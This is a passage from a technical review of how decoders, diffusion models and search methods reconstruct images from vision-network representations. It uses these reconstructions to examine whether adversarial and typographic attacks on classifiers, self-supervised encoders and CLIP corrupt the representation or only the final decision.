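Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, whose weights stayed fixed, and took the representation $\phi_i$ of each photograph $x_i$ at one layer. A second network $f$ then learned to predict the photograph from the representation by minimising

$$\sum_i \|x_i - f(\phi_i)\|_2^2 .$$

If several photographs share a representation, the single picture with the smallest total squared distance to them is their average. An ideal decoder therefore returns

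$$\hat f(\phi_0)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \phi=\phi_0\,].$$

The decoder's reconstruction is sharp except where the representation leaves details undetermined, which come out blurred. If a layer has kept a panda's colours but not its position, the decoder produces a grey smear everywhere the panda might have been. Training the decoder takes a long time, but each reconstruction then takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for a search.

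Search minimises the difference between the picture's representation and the target, without comparing the picture with the original photograph. A decoder is trained to minimise the difference between the picture and the photograph, so the picture's own representation may not match the target. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, measured both errors for AlexNet, as percentages of the average distance between two different test images or between their representations. FC6 is the first fully connected layer, and FC8 gives the logits.

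| Method | FC6, error in the image | FC6, error in the representation | FC8, error in the image | FC8, error in the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% | 84% | 9% |
| Decoder, pixel error only | 46% | 79% | – | – |
| Decoder, three-part loss | 55% | 48% | 63% | 29% |

At FC6, the decoder trained on pixel error produces the picture closest to the original photograph. But when AlexNet processes that picture, the resulting representation is 79% as far from the target representation as an unrelated photograph's would be. A decoder trained this way estimates which photographs usually produce a given representation, and its picture need not produce that representation itself. For an attacked image, the decoder also extrapolates, because its training pairs contain only ordinary photographs.

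The three-part loss was the main change in the 2016 work. It adds two terms to the pixel error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{feat}}\sum_i\|C(G(\phi_i))-C(x_i)\|_2^2+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{img}}\sum_i\|G(\phi_i)-x_i\|_2^2 .$$

$G$ is the decoder, and $C$ computes the features of an image at a layer of some fixed network, in most experiments AlexNet. The middle term comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the decoder's pictures from photographs while the decoder learns to fool it. This "adversarial loss" is unrelated to adversarial examples. When Dosovitskiy and Brox left out the discriminator, the pictures were noisy. When they left out the feature term, the pictures were sharp but did not show the objects in the original photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurred average satisfies the other two terms.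 A sharp reconstruction can thus show the wrong object even when the input is not an adversarial example.

Dosovitskiy and Brox could encode and decode a picture several times in a row without changing it much when they used all three terms, but the pictures soon drifted from the original when they used the pixel error alone.

### Following an attack from layer to layer

When a decoder produces only one image per representation, that image doesn't show which of its details the representation leaves undetermined. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) describes a decoder that can produce many different images for the same representation. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) encoded the details missing from the representation separately, so that they could hold those details fixed while an attack changed the representation.

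Their method has two parts. The first is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and restore them. Its encoder $E$ turns a 128 by 128 pixel image into a code $\bar z$ of 128 numbers, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. The autoencoder does not depend on the classifier under study, so the same one can be used for all layers.

The second part is an invertible network $t$, whose input anyone can recover exactly from its output. Given the classifier's representation $z=\Phi(x)$ at some layer, it converts the picture's code into another list of 128 numbers, $v$, and back:

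$$v=t(\bar z\mid z),\qquad \bar z=t^{-1}(v\mid z).$$

Training minimises, over many photographs,

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|t(E(x)\mid\Phi(x))\big\|^2-\log\big|\det\nabla t(E(x)\mid\Phi(x))\big| ,$$

up to a constant. The first term pulls $v$ towards zero. The second penalises $t$ for squeezing different codes together, so $t$ cannot simply map everything to zero. The best compromise is a $v$ that looks like Gaussian noise whatever $z$ is. If $v$ still contained something that $z$ already determines, such as the species, $t$ could lower the loss by removing it. After training, $v$ ideally holds what the layer has discarded and nothing else.

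To examine an attack, Rombach and colleagues computed $v$ from the original photograph $x$. They then passed the attacked photograph $x^*$ through the classifier, took its representation $z^*=\Phi(x^*)$, and decoded it together with the old $v$:

$$\bar x^{*}=D\big(t^{-1}(v\mid z^{*})\big).$$

Any difference between this picture and the one decoded from the original representation comes from the change in $z$. Bordes and colleagues later used the same protocol with a different decoder to compare supervised and self-supervised encoders.

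In the main example, ResNet-101 correctly labelled a photograph of a Siamese cat, but labelled it "mountain lion" after an FGSM attack. Reconstructions from deeper layers looked gradually more like a mountain lion, and Rombach and colleagues conclude that the attack acts on the semantic content of the deep layers. This suggests that the error is already present before the classification head.

Because $v$ is fixed, it carries the discarded details of the original photograph into every picture. These details should favour the Siamese cat, but the animal changed anyway, which makes the result stronger in one respect. However, the pictures are not reconstructions from the attacked representation alone, so any pose or background that survives in a deep layer's picture may have come from $v$.

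In four other examples, the attack changed the label from snow leopard to leopard, from African hunting dog to dhole (an Asian wild dog), from West Highland white terrier to Yorkshire terrier, and from Blenheim spaniel to Japanese spaniel. In all five cases the new label is a close relative of the old one, as often happens with an untargeted attack on ImageNet. So the reconstruction has to change only a little to match the new label, and viewers have to judge the difference between two cats or two terriers in a 128 by 128 pixel picture. The paper doesn't give the attack's $\epsilon$.

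The decoder's training images may also have influenced its reconstructions. For their comparison with earlier methods, Rombach and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on images of animals, mostly carnivores. If they used the same autoencoder for the attacks, as the choice of examples suggests, it could hardly have produced anything but an animal. A representation halfway between a cat and nothing recognisable would probably still have been decoded as a cat.

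Another of their experiments shows how much a decoder can add to a reconstruction. They took patches of pure texture, computed the final representation of each in ResNet-50, and decoded it with BigGAN, a large image generator. This produced complete objects of the matching class. A mountain lion in a reconstruction may therefore mean only that the deep layer encodes something like a mountain lion's fur.

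Rombach and colleagues also measured how much information each layer discards, as the share of the variation in $\bar z$ that remains when they fix the layer's representation and vary only $v$. This share correlated strongly with how far the attack had changed the picture at that layer, and they concluded from this that discarding information causes vulnerability. The correlation only weakly supports a causal claim, because both quantities increase with depth, and a perturbation that simply grew at every layer would produce the same pattern.

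These pictures seem to contradict Ganeshan and colleagues' inversions, in which the original object reappeared from a late block of Inception-V3 after PGD. However, the two studies use different networks, attacks and inversion methods. Search looks for an image that matches every number in a late layer's grid of activations, including the layout of the scene. In the other method, a small embedding network condenses the representation, and the invertible network uses the result to produce a code of 128 numbers. If the attack preserves most of the layout but changes the features that distinguish one cat from another, search could return something close to the original photograph while the decoder produces a different cat. Neither paper tests this explanation, since neither applies both methods to the same attacked image.

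### A generator that starts from the logits

Teterwak and colleagues (2021) decoded only the logits, the numbers that determine the classifier's label. They adapted BigGAN, which normally generates a natural-looking image of a requested class, by replacing the class input with all 1,000 logits. The generator $G$ receives the logits $z$ and 120 random numbers $n$ and returns a reconstruction $\hat x=G(z,n)$ of 64 by 64 pixels.

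The logits enter at the normalisation steps inside the generator. Each step takes the activations $a$ of one channel, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Small networks then compute a new scale $s(z)$ and a new offset $o(z)$ from the logits, and the channel becomes

$$a_{\text{new}} = o(z) + s(z)\cdot\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

In this way the logits influence the picture at every stage, from its rough layout to its texture.

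The discriminator gives each pair of an image $\bar x$ and a list of logits a single score:

$$D(\bar x,z)=(w_1+W_2z)^{\top}\Psi(\bar x).$$

$\Psi(\bar x)$ is a list of features that a deep network computes from the image. The product $w_1^{\top}\Psi(\bar x)$ scores whether the image looks real. The product $(W_2z)^{\top}\Psi(\bar x)$ scores whether it fits the logits. Training pushes the score above 1 for photographs paired with their own logits and below −1 for generated images, while the generator learns to raise the score of its images:

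$$\mathcal{L}_D=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-1,D(G(z,n),z))-\min(1,D(x,z))\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_G=-\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z,n),z)\big].$$

To do well, the discriminator has to learn roughly which images produce which logits, so it becomes an approximate copy of the classifier. Neither loss compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel, so the generator is not penalized for drawing a dog facing the other way if the logits are the same for both directions.

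Teterwak and colleagues trained one such generator for each of three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3. Reconstructions of ordinary photographs kept colours, textures and most backgrounds, but often lost left-right orientation and the number and exact positions of objects.

Three checks compare the two versions of ResNet-152. In the first, four people saw each of 64 original images with two reconstructions and chose the closer reconstruction. The second is LPIPS, which measures visual difference using the features of a trained network, so a lower score means a closer match. For the third, Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of 500 photographs from 50 classes through the classifier and counted how often it gave the same label as for the original photograph.

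| Check | Robust ResNet-152 | Standard ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' choice of the closer reconstruction | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.3138 | 0.3755 |
| Same label after re-encoding, correctly classified originals | 54% | 49.3% |
| Same label after re-encoding, misclassified originals | 35% | 29.9% |

The robust network does better on all of them. LPIPS is less reliable for comparing different kinds of decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox's method scored slightly better on it (0.3092), although the viewers chose Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions 87.5% of the time. This is probably because Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder is trained on a loss similar to LPIPS.

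Engstrom and colleagues found that search works much better on robust networks. This could mean that robust networks encode more about the picture, or only that their gradients guide the search better. A decoder does not use the classifier's gradients, so Teterwak and colleagues take its better reconstructions from robust networks as evidence that these networks encode more. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* reports the same advantage for robust versions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet. Standard networks may still encode as much, but in a form that is harder for a decoder to learn.

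### Photographs that the network misclassifies without an attack

Before turning to attacks, Teterwak and colleagues decoded ordinary test photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. The reconstructions looked about as faithful as those of correctly classified photographs, for both the robust and the standard network. They did not shift towards the wrong class. Teterwak and colleagues infer that these errors come from flawed decision boundaries, not a flawed representation.

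The re-encoding check weakens this inference. When a misclassified photograph was decoded and passed through the robust network again, the label stayed the same only 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, the reconstruction had lost or altered something that had produced the original label, so a viewer who finds it faithful is judging a picture that lacks part of what the logits contained. Part of the drop from 54% has a harmless explanation, though, because misclassified photographs probably lie closer to a decision boundary, where a small inaccuracy in the reconstruction is enough to change the label.

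Many natural errors would also be hard to see in the reconstructions. A network can classify a photograph as "keyboard" when the correct label is "desk" because the photograph shows a keyboard on a desk, and a perfect reconstruction would fit both labels. If the network confuses two breeds of terrier, a reconstruction of 64 by 64 pixels may not show which breed the logits encode.

### The same decoder after an FGSM attack

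Teterwak and colleagues attacked photographs using FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and picked those on which the attack fooled both versions of ResNet-152. Although the robust network mislabeled these attacked images, the reconstructions from its logits kept the original objects and their shapes, and lost little compared with the reconstructions of the unattacked photographs.

With the standard network, some reconstructions changed. In the clearest case, a fire engine, the reconstructed vehicle had a different colour and shape after the attack and no longer looked like a fire engine.

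Teterwak and colleagues change each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$ but do not state the pixel scale. This limit is 25.5 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 12.75 if they run from −1 to 1, like the output of their generator. Both values are larger than the 8 levels that Ganeshan and colleagues used, and the higher one exceeds the 16 levels that Kurakin and colleagues set as their limit. Some of the damage to the standard network's reconstructions may therefore come from noise that people could see in the input.

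The robust network came from Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). Their method trains a network so that its loss changes almost linearly within a small region around each image. If the loss were perfectly linear, FGSM's single step would be the best possible attack of its size. Inside the training region, FGSM should therefore be a fairly strong attack on this network, although it is weak against a standard one. But *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* gives the ImageNet training radii as 4 and 16 grey levels, so an $\epsilon$ of 25.5 would lie outside the region.

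### Why a wrong largest logit need not change the picture

A generator that received only the classifier's label for an adversarial image would draw the wrong class. The full set of 1,000 logits carries more information about the final representation, because each logit is a different weighted sum of the representation's 2,048 numbers. An attack can change which logit is largest without changing the rest much.

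Suppose a photograph of a panda has a logit of 14 for "panda" and 9 for "gibbon", and an attack changes them to 11 and 12 without changing the other 998. The label flips, but the logit vector moves by only $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.2$. Teterwak and colleagues found that, for the standard ResNet-152, the logits of photographs lie a mean distance of 42.33 from their class average. The attack would move the panda's logits about a tenth of that distance. A decoder whose pictures change gradually with the logits would produce nearly the same panda.

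Dosovitskiy and Brox found direct evidence in 2015 that the largest logits contribute little to a reconstruction. They changed the color of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, then decoded AlexNet's logits for each version using all the logits, only the five largest, or all of them with the five largest set to zero. Removing the five largest hardly affected the reconstruction, which depended mostly on the other 995. An attack that only reorders the leading classes would therefore leave intact most of the information the decoder uses.

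Teterwak and colleagues also added the same constant to every logit. This leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the label, unchanged, but it altered the contrast and sharpness of the images reconstructed from the robust network's logits.

Real attacks change far more than two logits, however. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that reconstructions from the layers just before AlexNet's logits depend mainly on which units are active and hardly on how strongly. Silencing a random half of the units damaged the reconstructions substantially. Sabour and colleagues measured how an attack on the label changes which units are active in CaffeNet, the same close copy of AlexNet. At FC7, 39% of the units active for either the original or the attacked image were active for both. If both images activate equally many units, about 56% of the original's active units remain active, and other units replace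 the rest. Decoding FC7 after such an attack should therefore give a clearly worse picture than decoding it before. Whether an attack leaves the reconstruction intact depends on how much of the representation it changes besides the part that decides the label.

An intact reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a better classification head would correct the error. The generator is a deep network, so it can use combinations of logits that a linear head cannot. The reconstruction shows that enough information about the fire engine or the panda has survived for some program to recover it, but that program may have to be much more complex than the classifier's last layer.

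### Other explanations for the fire engine

The standard network's reconstructions may have changed because its logits had come to describe another object, or because the generator had failed to decode logits unlike any in its training. A test by Teterwak and colleagues makes the second explanation plausible. They gave the classifiers images from other collections, such as small photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and decoded the logits with the generators trained on ImageNet. The reconstructions were substantially better for the robust network than for the standard one. Unfamiliar images evidently do more harm to the standard network's logits, or to the generator's ability to decode them, and an attacked image is unfamiliar too.

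In the other test, Teterwak and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.55 to every logit, which moves the logit vector a distance of about 23. Although this noise points towards no particular class, it changed the content of the reconstructed picture much more for the standard network than for the robust one. They explain this by a tighter grouping of the standard network's logits, but the distances they give as support, 42.33 for the standard network and 43.78 for the robust one, differ by only 3%.

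Running the changed reconstruction back through the classifier would help distinguish the two explanations. If the network gave it the same wrong label as the attacked photograph, the generator would have produced an image consistent with the logits. Teterwak and colleagues report this check only for ordinary photographs. They also say that the vehicle no longer looks like a fire engine but don't name an object it resembles instead, so the example is consistent with either a damaged representation or a representation of a different class.

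Both studies used FGSM alone. A many-step attack such as PGD raises the loss more with the same $\epsilon$, and it might change the robust network's logits enough to change the reconstructed object. Similarly, Qin and colleagues warn that networks trained to resist weak attacks break down under stronger ones. Teterwak and colleagues also chose only photographs on which the attack fooled both networks, which may have favoured images that were already close to the robust network's decision boundary. A small change in the logits is enough to flip the label of such an image, so its reconstruction would be more likely to stay intact. Neither study reports how many attacked images decode to the original object, the new class or neither, so the Siamese cat and the fire engine could be typical or unusually striking cases.

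## Diffusion decoders applied to self-supervised and CLIP encoders

A diffusion model can generate any number of pictures from one representation, so if an attacked image of a dog decodes to a lion, researchers can check whether it does so every time. Bordes and colleagues used such a decoder to compare supervised and self-supervised encoders under attack. OpenAI built another for its CLIP encoder.

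### Decoding by removing noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, it receives a photograph $x_0$ mixed with Gaussian noise $n$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n ,$$

where the noise level $t$ is random and $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. The network has to estimate the noise in the mixture. Bordes and colleagues call their version the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model, or RCDM, because its network also receives the photograph's representation $h$. Training minimises

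$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|n-n_\theta(x_t,t,h)\big\|^2 .$$

When the noise level is high, little of the photograph is visible and $h$ is the best clue to what it contained, so the network learns to rely on $h$. To decode a representation, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, using the same $h$ throughout. Different starting noise gives a different picture.

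Bordes and colleagues trained a separate RCDM for each encoder, without labels. One layer reduces the 2,048 numbers from a ResNet-50 to 512, which enter the diffusion network at its normalisation steps, much as the logits enter Teterwak and colleagues' generator.

An ideal RCDM samples from $p(x\mid h)$, the distribution of natural images that share the representation $h$. If $h$ doesn't determine the background, Dosovitskiy and Brox's first decoder would blur it, while RCDM might put the animal on grass in one sample and indoors in the next. Similarly, if $h$ fitted dogs and lions equally well, the probability that seven samples would all show dogs is only 1/128, so seven dogs would be good evidence that $h$ specifies a dog.

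RCDM's samples do differ in class when the representation leaves the class unclear, as they should. Bordes and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations and picked the photographs about which it was most and least confident. The samples for the most confident cases all belonged to the photograph's class, while those for the least confident cases belonged to more than one class.

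The decoder also showed that self-supervised encoders keep more detail than they would need to predict the label. Samples from their representations nearly reproduced the photograph, including the animal's pose and size, while samples from the supervised representation varied much more in appearance and background. This is a little surprising, since self-supervised training rewards invariance to crops and colour changes. But the training loss acts on the output of the projector, a small extra network that researchers discard after training. Samples from the projector's output varied far more than samples from the encoder's, so most of the invariance seems to arise in the projector.

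### A dog attacked towards "lion"

To attack each encoder, Bordes and colleagues trained a linear probe, a linear classifier on top of the unchanged encoder, to predict ImageNet labels. They altered a photograph of a dog with one FGSM step towards the label "lion", at increasing values of $\epsilon$. The attack follows the gradient through the encoder, so they made separate altered pictures for each one. They then decoded the representation of each altered picture with RCDM.

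With the supervised encoder, both the label and the decoded animal changed from dog to lion, even at values of $\epsilon$ too small to visibly alter the photograph. With encoders trained using SimCLR and SwAV, two self-supervised methods, RCDM's reconstructions continued to show dogs until $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.5, when the perturbation had become visible.

For the supervised encoder, this is better evidence of a changed representation than Rombach and colleagues' Siamese cat. A viewer can tell a dog from a lion more easily than one cat from another. Rombach and colleagues also fed details of the original photograph into every picture, whereas RCDM receives only the representation and random noise. The attack targeted the linear probe's output without access to the decoder, so the decoder's image of a lion is separate evidence about what the same 2,048 numbers represent.

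The reconstruction is not fully independent of the probe, though. A supervised representation constrains little besides the class, so the decoder has little other information to use. An attack that changes the numbers the probe uses to separate dogs from lions probably also changes the ones the decoder uses.

The attack aimed for the label "lion", but according to Bordes and colleagues, the self-supervised models kept the original label or switched to another breed of dog until the perturbation became visible. The decoded image of a dog therefore shows only that neither the representation nor the decision changed much. It doesn't show that the representation still describes a dog when the model labels the image "lion".

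In a pure decision error, the label would be wrong but the decoded image would still show the original animal. Bordes and colleagues put a red square around images that the linear probe misclassified in their main figure. For the self-supervised encoders at small $\epsilon$, a red square could only mean a wrong breed, so a decoded dog would show a decision error only if viewers could tell its breed. At large $\epsilon$, the label may be further from the truth, but anyone can see that the input has been altered.

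So the experiment is better evidence of how well the encoders resist this attack than of where their errors arise, and the attack is weak. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, even untargeted FGSM left roughly a third of ImageNet photographs with the correct label. Forcing one chosen label in a single step should be harder still. The published pictures show only one dog, and the attack could easily have failed on it by chance.

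The size of the perturbation is also uncertain, because Bordes and colleagues define $\epsilon$ only as the multiplier on the gradient's sign, without giving the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 is 128 grey levels, which would severely degrade most photographs. Many ImageNet networks instead receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation, about 0.225, which would make 0.5 about 29 grey levels. The second reading fits the description "visible" better, though 29 grey levels is still nearly twice the limit that Kurakin and colleagues used.

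The supervised encoder was also trained together with a linear classification head, so it learned to make the classes linearly separable, whereas SimCLR and SwAV were trained without one. The self-supervised models may have resisted the attack only because the loss through their probes curves more, which would hinder FGSM's single step more than a many-step attack.

### How faithful the decoders were

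RCDM was also less faithful for the supervised encoder. To measure faithfulness, Bordes and colleagues passed its samples through the encoder again and ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by their distance from each sample's representation. The photograph that supplied $h$ has rank 1 if it is nearest. The mean reciprocal rank averages $1/\text{rank}$ for that photograph across samples, so a few very bad samples affect it less than they would affect the mean rank.

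| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

Every encoder except the last is self-supervised. Let $p$ be the share of the supervised encoder's samples with rank 1. Each of the other samples contributes at most one half to the average of 0.69, so $p+(1-p)/2\ge 0.69$ and $p$ is at least 38%. Each rank-1 sample contributes 1, so $p$ is also at most 69%. For at least three in ten of these samples, then, another photograph was closer to the sample than the right one.

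This probably doesn't explain the lion by itself. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, and supervised training makes the representations of a class more similar. When a photograph ranks fifth or sixth, the ones ranked above it are therefore most likely of the same class. Bordes and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor ranks. This loss of detail would turn one dog into a similar dog. But the table describes ordinary photographs, and a decoder that works well on those can do worse on an attacked one.

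Another of their tests gives reason to worry about this. They used an RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs to decode DINO representations of segmentation masks, which are flat coloured maps of street scenes, and the results were poor. An RCDM trained on such masks reconstructed them almost exactly from the same encoder, so the representations contained information that the first decoder could not use. An attacked image may be just as unfamiliar to the decoder. RCDM produced a clean image of a lion from the supervised encoder, which could mean either that the representation lay among those of lions or that the decoder produced the closest match to its training images. As with the fire engine, passing the reconstructions through the encoder again would help to tell which.

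### Stronger attacks on self-supervised encoders

Later work makes it unlikely that self-supervised encoders in general still represent the dog after an attack. In 2025, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2 and other widely used encoders with PGD in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. These encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and compute a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. They also compute a class token that summarises the whole picture.

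Their task-agnostic attack ignores labels and pushes the representation away from its original position:

$$\min_x\ \cos\big(f(x)-\mu,\ f(x_0)-\mu\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le \tfrac{8}{255} .$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $f(x)$ is the class token, the patch tokens or both, and $\mu$ is the average representation of a set of training images. Subtracting $\mu$ matters because some encoders' representations all lie on one side of zero, which gives even unrelated photographs a high cosine similarity. The attack takes 50 steps. Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 grey levels per pixel value.

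They also ran ordinary attacks on two heads trained on the frozen encoder. One classified the picture, and the other segmented it, assigning a class to every part. The results below are percentages for the smallest DINOv2 model. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
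| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |

A perturbation much smaller than the one in the dog experiment reduces the accuracy of a classifier built on a self-supervised encoder to zero, so the classifier is not robust. Pulfer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DINO training made classifiers no more secure than supervised training did.

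The attack on the classification head is the most informative about where the error arises. Its objective did not include segmentation, yet the segmentation score fell from 81.4 to 19.8. The two heads share only the encoder, so the damage must already be in the encoder's output. If the attack had only moved the representation slightly, across a nearby boundary of the classification head, the segmentation head should have kept working.

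This inference is limited because both heads learned the same set of object classes. If the attack makes the tokens of a horse resemble those of a cow, the segmentation head may draw the outline correctly but label the region "cow", and the score drops just as it would if the outline had vanished. The scores are therefore consistent with a representation of another animal in the same pose, or of nothing recognisable. A decoded picture would show which it is.

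Attacks aimed at the representation itself also cause failures in tasks less similar to classification. In a search for photographs of the same building, precision on easy queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest. PaliGemma, a language model that receives images through the SigLIP encoder, lost most of its ability to describe pictures, with its CIDEr score dropping from 131.4 to 16.4. These failures are less informative about ordinary adversarial examples, because the attack is designed to ruin the representation for any program that uses it.

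Even here, the attacked encoder output may still contain information about the object. On CLIP, the attack reduced accuracy over 1,000 ImageNet classes from 55.95% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from guessing. An output that had lost the object should do about as well as guessing, while one that had moved to the opposite side of the average would match the right class less often than chance. In the extreme case of a cosine of −1, flipping the sign would recover the original direction exactly, but a decoder trained on ordinary photographs would not flip it and would draw something else.

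Pulfer and colleagues also tested perturbations on altered copies of the encoder. An attack on DINOv2's features reduced the accuracy of a classifier on the original encoder to 0.2% on ten easy ImageNet classes. On the same pictures, accuracy was 92.4% after they had trained all of the encoder's weights further, and 10.4% after they had used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect depends on the exact weights, so the altered pictures evidently don't contain a new object that any competent encoder would notice. A decoder for one encoder might therefore return a jumble where a decoder for its retrained copy returned the photograph.

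### The apple labelled "iPod"

In the most striking case, CLIP gives an image the wrong label, but the picture decoded from its embedding shows the right object. The cause is a typographic attack, which places a visible written word on or next to an object instead of adding a hidden perturbation. The best-known example, which Goh and colleagues published in 2021, is a Granny Smith apple with a piece of paper on it that reads "iPod".

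CLIP has no fixed head. To classify an image, it compares the image's representation $z$ with the representations $t_k$ of several candidate captions:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(z,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(z,t_j)}} ,$$

where $s$ is a scale factor from training. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, offered it three labels. For the apple alone, "Granny Smith" received 100%. With the note, "iPod" received 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%.

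They then decoded the representation with unCLIP, which generates images from CLIP representations with a diffusion model. It generated apples with high probability and never an iPod. By the standard applied to the attacked panda, the representation still seems to encode the original object, even though the classification doesn't reflect it.

The image's similarities to the two labels differ much less than the probabilities do. The ratio of 99.98 to 0.02 is about 5,000, whose natural logarithm is 8.5, so the two cosines differ by $8.5/s$. In OpenAI's released CLIP models, $s$ is about 100. If $s$ was similar here, the image's cosine with "iPod" was only 0.085 higher than its cosine with "Granny Smith", on a scale from −1 to 1. A representation can therefore lie near both captions even when one of them gets almost all of the probability.

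Rohin Shah had made a similar point in the *Alignment Newsletter* before unCLIP existed. He suggested that CLIP may well "know" that the picture shows an apple with a piece of paper, but that the test forces it to complete a caption with one class name. Gwern Branwen replied with examples in which better-worded captions greatly reduced the error. None of the three labels that Ramesh and colleagues offered describes an apple with a note on it.

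The apples in Ramesh and colleagues' decoded images may not come from the CLIP representation alone. unCLIP describes an image by its CLIP representation $z$ and a noise image $x_T$, which they compute by running the diffusion process backwards from the input. $x_T$ holds whatever $z$ lacks, so the two together reproduce the input. To make variations, they decode both but add fresh random noise along the way, and the more they add, the less of $x_T$ survives. They describe the apples as variations. If they made them this way, some information about the apple could have reached the pictures through $x_T$ rather than through CLIP. Decoding $z$ from unrelated starting noise, as RCDM does, would rule this out.

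The absence of iPods is also weaker evidence than it would be with RCDM, because unCLIP can use guidance. Guidance compares the noise estimates with and without $z$ and exaggerates the difference, which makes pictures sharper and less varied. If $z$ fitted apples somewhat better than iPods, guided samples might show only apples.

### How CLIP encodes the object and the word

Experiments that don't use a decoder support the same conclusion for written words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted wrong class names onto photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At each layer of several CLIP models, they trained one linear probe to predict the object from the class token and another to predict the pasted word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose abruptly, and was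 above 99% at the last layer.

A few attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, carry the word into the class token. Hufe and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention fell on the patches with text, then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time, for the class token only. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on the labelled photographs and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by less than one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. Accuracy on the labelled photographs rose by 17 to 22 points, with the largest gain from 46.7% to 68.8%.

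Switching off these heads adds no information about the object, so the object must already have been in the representation, together with a word that outweighed it. Hufe and colleagues confirmed the role of the heads by varying how much they attended to the text patches. The more the heads attended to the text, the more often the attack succeeded.

A comparison in the same paper comes even closer to testing a new head on an unchanged encoder, as the panda example requires. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Azuma and Matsui, trains one extra token on the caption side of CLIP and leaves the image encoder alone, which in effect replaces the head. It raised accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8% on one set of photographs with real written labels, but by only 8 to 10 points on two others. For many of these pictures, the unchanged representation contained enough information for a head of the same form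 to identify the object.

This is strong evidence for a decision error, but the attack is unusual. The picture contains the legible word "iPod", so a representation that encodes both an apple and the word is accurate. A pixel perturbation adds nothing that people can see, so the picture has no second accurate description for the representation to encode.

CLIP responds differently to typographic and pixel attacks. Stanislav Fort, whose experiments Shah summarised, added a handwritten label with the correct class to every picture in CIFAR-10, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. An imperceptible pixel attack still changed CLIP's answer despite the label. Adding a new copy of the label restored the correct answer, and another pixel attack changed it again. Fort also perturbed only the label or only the rest of the picture, but didn't find a simple explanation. We therefore can't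 tell from the apples that unCLIP drew what it would draw after a pixel attack.

### Decoders for newer encoders

Decoders now exist for most of the encoders in current use. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained them for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv2, InternViT and SAM, an encoder built for segmentation. Each decoder is a non-diffusion model made of four transformer blocks and some layers that enlarge the result, trained on 115,000 photographs to minimise the squared pixel error. It returns one picture per representation and, like Dosovitskiy and Brox's first decoder, tends to blur what it can't determine.

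These decoders read the whole grid of patch tokens. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, SigLIP2 produces 14 by 14 tokens with 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has pixel values, while RCDM received only 2,048. After an attack, a decoder may still be able to reconstruct the original object from such a grid when it could not do so from a summary of 2,048 numbers, as may have happened with Mixed_7b.

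How much the grid retains depends on how the encoder was trained. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden patches and produce consistent features for different views of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2's features were better at every resolution. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (2026) reports the same advantage for encoders trained mainly on image tasks.

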